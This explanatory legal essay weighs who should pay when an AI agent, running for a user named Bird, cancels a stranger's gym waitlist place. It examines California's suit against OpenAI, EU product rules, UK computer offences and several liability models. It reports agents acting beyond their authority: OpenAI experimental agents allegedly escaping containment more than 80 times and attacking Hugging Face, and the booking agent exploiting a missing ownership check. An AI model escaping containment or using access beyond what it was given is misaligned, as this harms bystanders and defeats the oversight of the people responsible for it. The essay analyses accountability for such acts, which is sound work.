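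### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the rights of the whole community. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices.

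California calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state doesn't argue that OpenAI knew its agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. If that is true, OpenAI could have expected another escape without knowing who the victim would be.

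A similar argument, based on what Anthropic's February system card disclosed, could help the displaced gym member. A court that accepted California's reasoning might find that harm to some outsider was foreseeable, even though Anthropic had never heard of this gym. The member would still have to prove the other elements of negligence.

The rest of California's case applies poorly to the gym incident. OpenAI was running the agents itself, whereas Anthropic had supplied a model that Bird ran with other software. Bonta also alleges deception, but Anthropic had published its unfavourable findings. One lost waitlist place is hardly a public nuisance, though thousands of agents disrupting booking systems might be. Even if the state wins, its demands concern OpenAI's conduct and profits, not compensation for individuals.

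OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and listed the reports and safeguards it has produced since July. Being singled out is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it is a weak answer on foreseeability, since a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee.

### The European Union's product rules

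The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes closer to strict liability for developers. It covers software, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that there was a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts can presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the previous directive, from 1985, would govern a claim about that version.

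Even a newer model would probably not owe its maker a bill for the gym place, because the new directive compensates only certain kinds of damage:

| Damage covered | A cancelled waitlist place |
|---|---|
| Death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Annoyance is not a medical condition |
| Damage to property, with some exceptions | The member's belongings were unharmed, and a chance of joining a class is hardly property |
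| Destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes | The cancellation may have destroyed data, but the gym used that data to run its business |

The last category is the closest. The member could argue that her entry was personal because she joined the queue for her own leisure. But the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude data that someone uses for professional purposes, even if they also use it for other things. Under the recitals, purely economic loss does not create liability by itself either, so the $18 loss would not be enough. The category would fit much better if an agent had irretrievably deleted a stranger's family photographs.

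If the damage did qualify, the directive would apply to the companies behind the products, not to Bird. The booking software could be defective because it lacked a basic security check, and its maker would be no less liable to the victim because a third party had exploited the flaw. The model could be defective too. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. OpenClaw's developers might escape liability, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

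A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims, including some against users. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree on it. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. For a private user like Bird, this presumption would have applied only if he had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. Leaving OpenClaw on its default settings might not have met either condition.

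National law fills the gap, and the results vary by country. German negligence law generally doesn't protect people against purely financial loss. French law more readily compensates people for lost chances, and it makes people liable without fault for harm caused by things in their custody. A French court would have to decide whether software counts as such a thing. If software counts, Bird could have to pay the displaced member even if he had been careful.

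The member's most promising European claim is under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and has little to do with AI. Under the GDPR, a security failure that leads to the unlawful loss or alteration of personal data is a data breach, and her name on the waitlist is personal data. She could seek compensation from the gym or its software provider for inadequate security, including for non-financial harm. The EU's top court has ruled that such harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but she would still have to prove that she suffered some. The GDPR probably would not apply to Bird because he was acting in a purely personal capacity.

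A 2013 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally delete data without right, "at least for cases which are not minor". Cancelling a single gym waitlist place looks minor enough for them to leave out.

### The United Kingdom's computer offences

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 resembles the Australian Code more than the CFAA. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Securing access includes altering or erasing data, so the cancellation would count as access. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

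Section 3 covers unauthorised acts in relation to a computer and carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The person must know that the act is unauthorised and must either intend to impair the computer or its data or be reckless about impairing them. Impairment includes making data less reliable or hindering access to it. Causing an act counts as doing it, so a user could not escape section 3 just by having an agent send the request.

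The missing ownership check would help the defence less in the United Kingdom than in the United States. In 1999, the House of Lords ruled on a case in which an American Express employee could open any customer's account with her login but had authority to open only those assigned to her. The judges held that permission to see some accounts did not extend to others of the same kind. By the same reasoning, Bird's right to cancel his own reservation would not extend to the stranger's.

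In 2006 the High Court held that an email server owner's implied consent to receive email did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. A teenager had flooded his former employer with about five million emails, and his lawyers argued that an email server exists to receive email. The ruling undermines the argument that an owner consents to whatever the server accepts.

Both offences still require the defendant to know that the access or act is unauthorised, so a prosecution over Bird's original question would probably fail for the same reason as in Australia.

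A civil claim would be difficult because English negligence law rarely compensates purely economic loss, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old product rules, covers injury and property damage, not a lost chance of attending a class. The member could still bring a claim under the UK GDPR, or argue that the gym had failed to provide its service with reasonable care and skill.

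### Making the user answer as a principal

One proposal would treat the user like a principal whose human agent caused harm while doing the principal's business. The best argument for this is that the user chose to delegate, benefits from the agent's work and decides what access to grant. The victim can also find the user more easily than anyone who worked on the model, since the server's records show whose account sent the request. Wu's agency argument supports the proposal, although it concerns permission to enter websites. He cites the traditional view that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

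In the gym case, Bird would owe the displaced member about $18 on the earlier estimate. The cancellation moved him closer to getting into the class and served nobody else's purpose, so it would be hard to call it a departure from his errand.

The main objection is that a user cannot supervise or understand an AI model the way an employer can a human assistant. A human assistant can also be sued personally, and so has a reason to refuse a harmful shortcut. If users had to pay for everything an agent did, someone who gave a harmless instruction could owe a large sum because of a fault in the model's training.

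### Strict liability for developers

Supporters of strict liability argue that only the developer can change the model, and that a victim has little hope of proving what went wrong during training. The California Attorney General's Office makes the related argument, about OpenAI's experiments, that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself. Florida already pleads both strict liability and negligence in its June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

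Under this rule, Anthropic would have to pay the $18 in the gym case. It could spread such costs over all its customers. At a hypothetical rate of one such loss per 10,000 tasks, the average cost would be 0.18 cents per task. This estimate leaves out rarer and much larger losses, which would be harder to insure.

However, if Anthropic always paid, the provider would have less reason to add the ownership check, and users would have less reason to turn on approval prompts. A malicious member could order an agent to clear the queue and leave Anthropic to pay for the harm. Courts could let Anthropic recover the money afterwards from the provider, user or member responsible, but this would bring back arguments about fault. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether "developer" includes volunteers who make free agent software.

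### Negligence and the cheapest precaution

A negligence standard could instead place the loss on whoever could most cheaply have prevented it. The idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, who developed it in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). American courts also have a formula for carelessness, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

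B < P × L

If the one-in-five rate from Aikido's test were accurate, the expected loss from each question like Bird's would be 0.2 × $18, or $3.60. Reading one clear approval prompt might cost the user 10 cents' worth of time, so leaving the prompts off would be careless if he had reason to expect the risk. If the provider had to spend $200 to add and test the ownership check, the check would be worth adding if it prevented at least 12 cancellations across all the gyms that use the software.

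The provider would probably pay most of the $18, since the precaution it could have taken was cheap and would have worked against people as well as agents. Bird might owe a share for ignoring the warning from the early booking. Anthropic's share is harder to calculate, because retraining a model is expensive but would reduce harm on many other services too.

This is the fairest of the compensation rules in principle, because it depends on each party's actual opportunity to prevent the harm. But somebody has to prove those costs and probabilities. The displaced member doesn't have the provider's code or Anthropic's training records, and an hour of an expert's time could cost more than the gym class.

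### A duty on the agent to follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to obey important laws even when their users tell them not to. They suggest that the law could place duties on agents without giving them rights or treating them as people. Such a duty would work before the harm occurs, and would protect others on the waitlist even from a user who knows what the agent is about to do and doesn't care.

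An agent would need good legal judgment to comply. The computer offences above depend partly on what a person knows, so someone would have to define what it means for software to "know" that a cancellation is unauthorised. The agent might also have to work out which country's law applies. A gym's booking window is a private rule, so an agent that follows the law might refuse to cancel the stranger's place but still book Bird's classes months ahead.

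An agent has no money, so if it broke this duty, the displaced member would go uncompensated unless lawmakers made a person or company pay. They could choose Anthropic, which trained the model to follow the law, or Bird, who put the agent to work.
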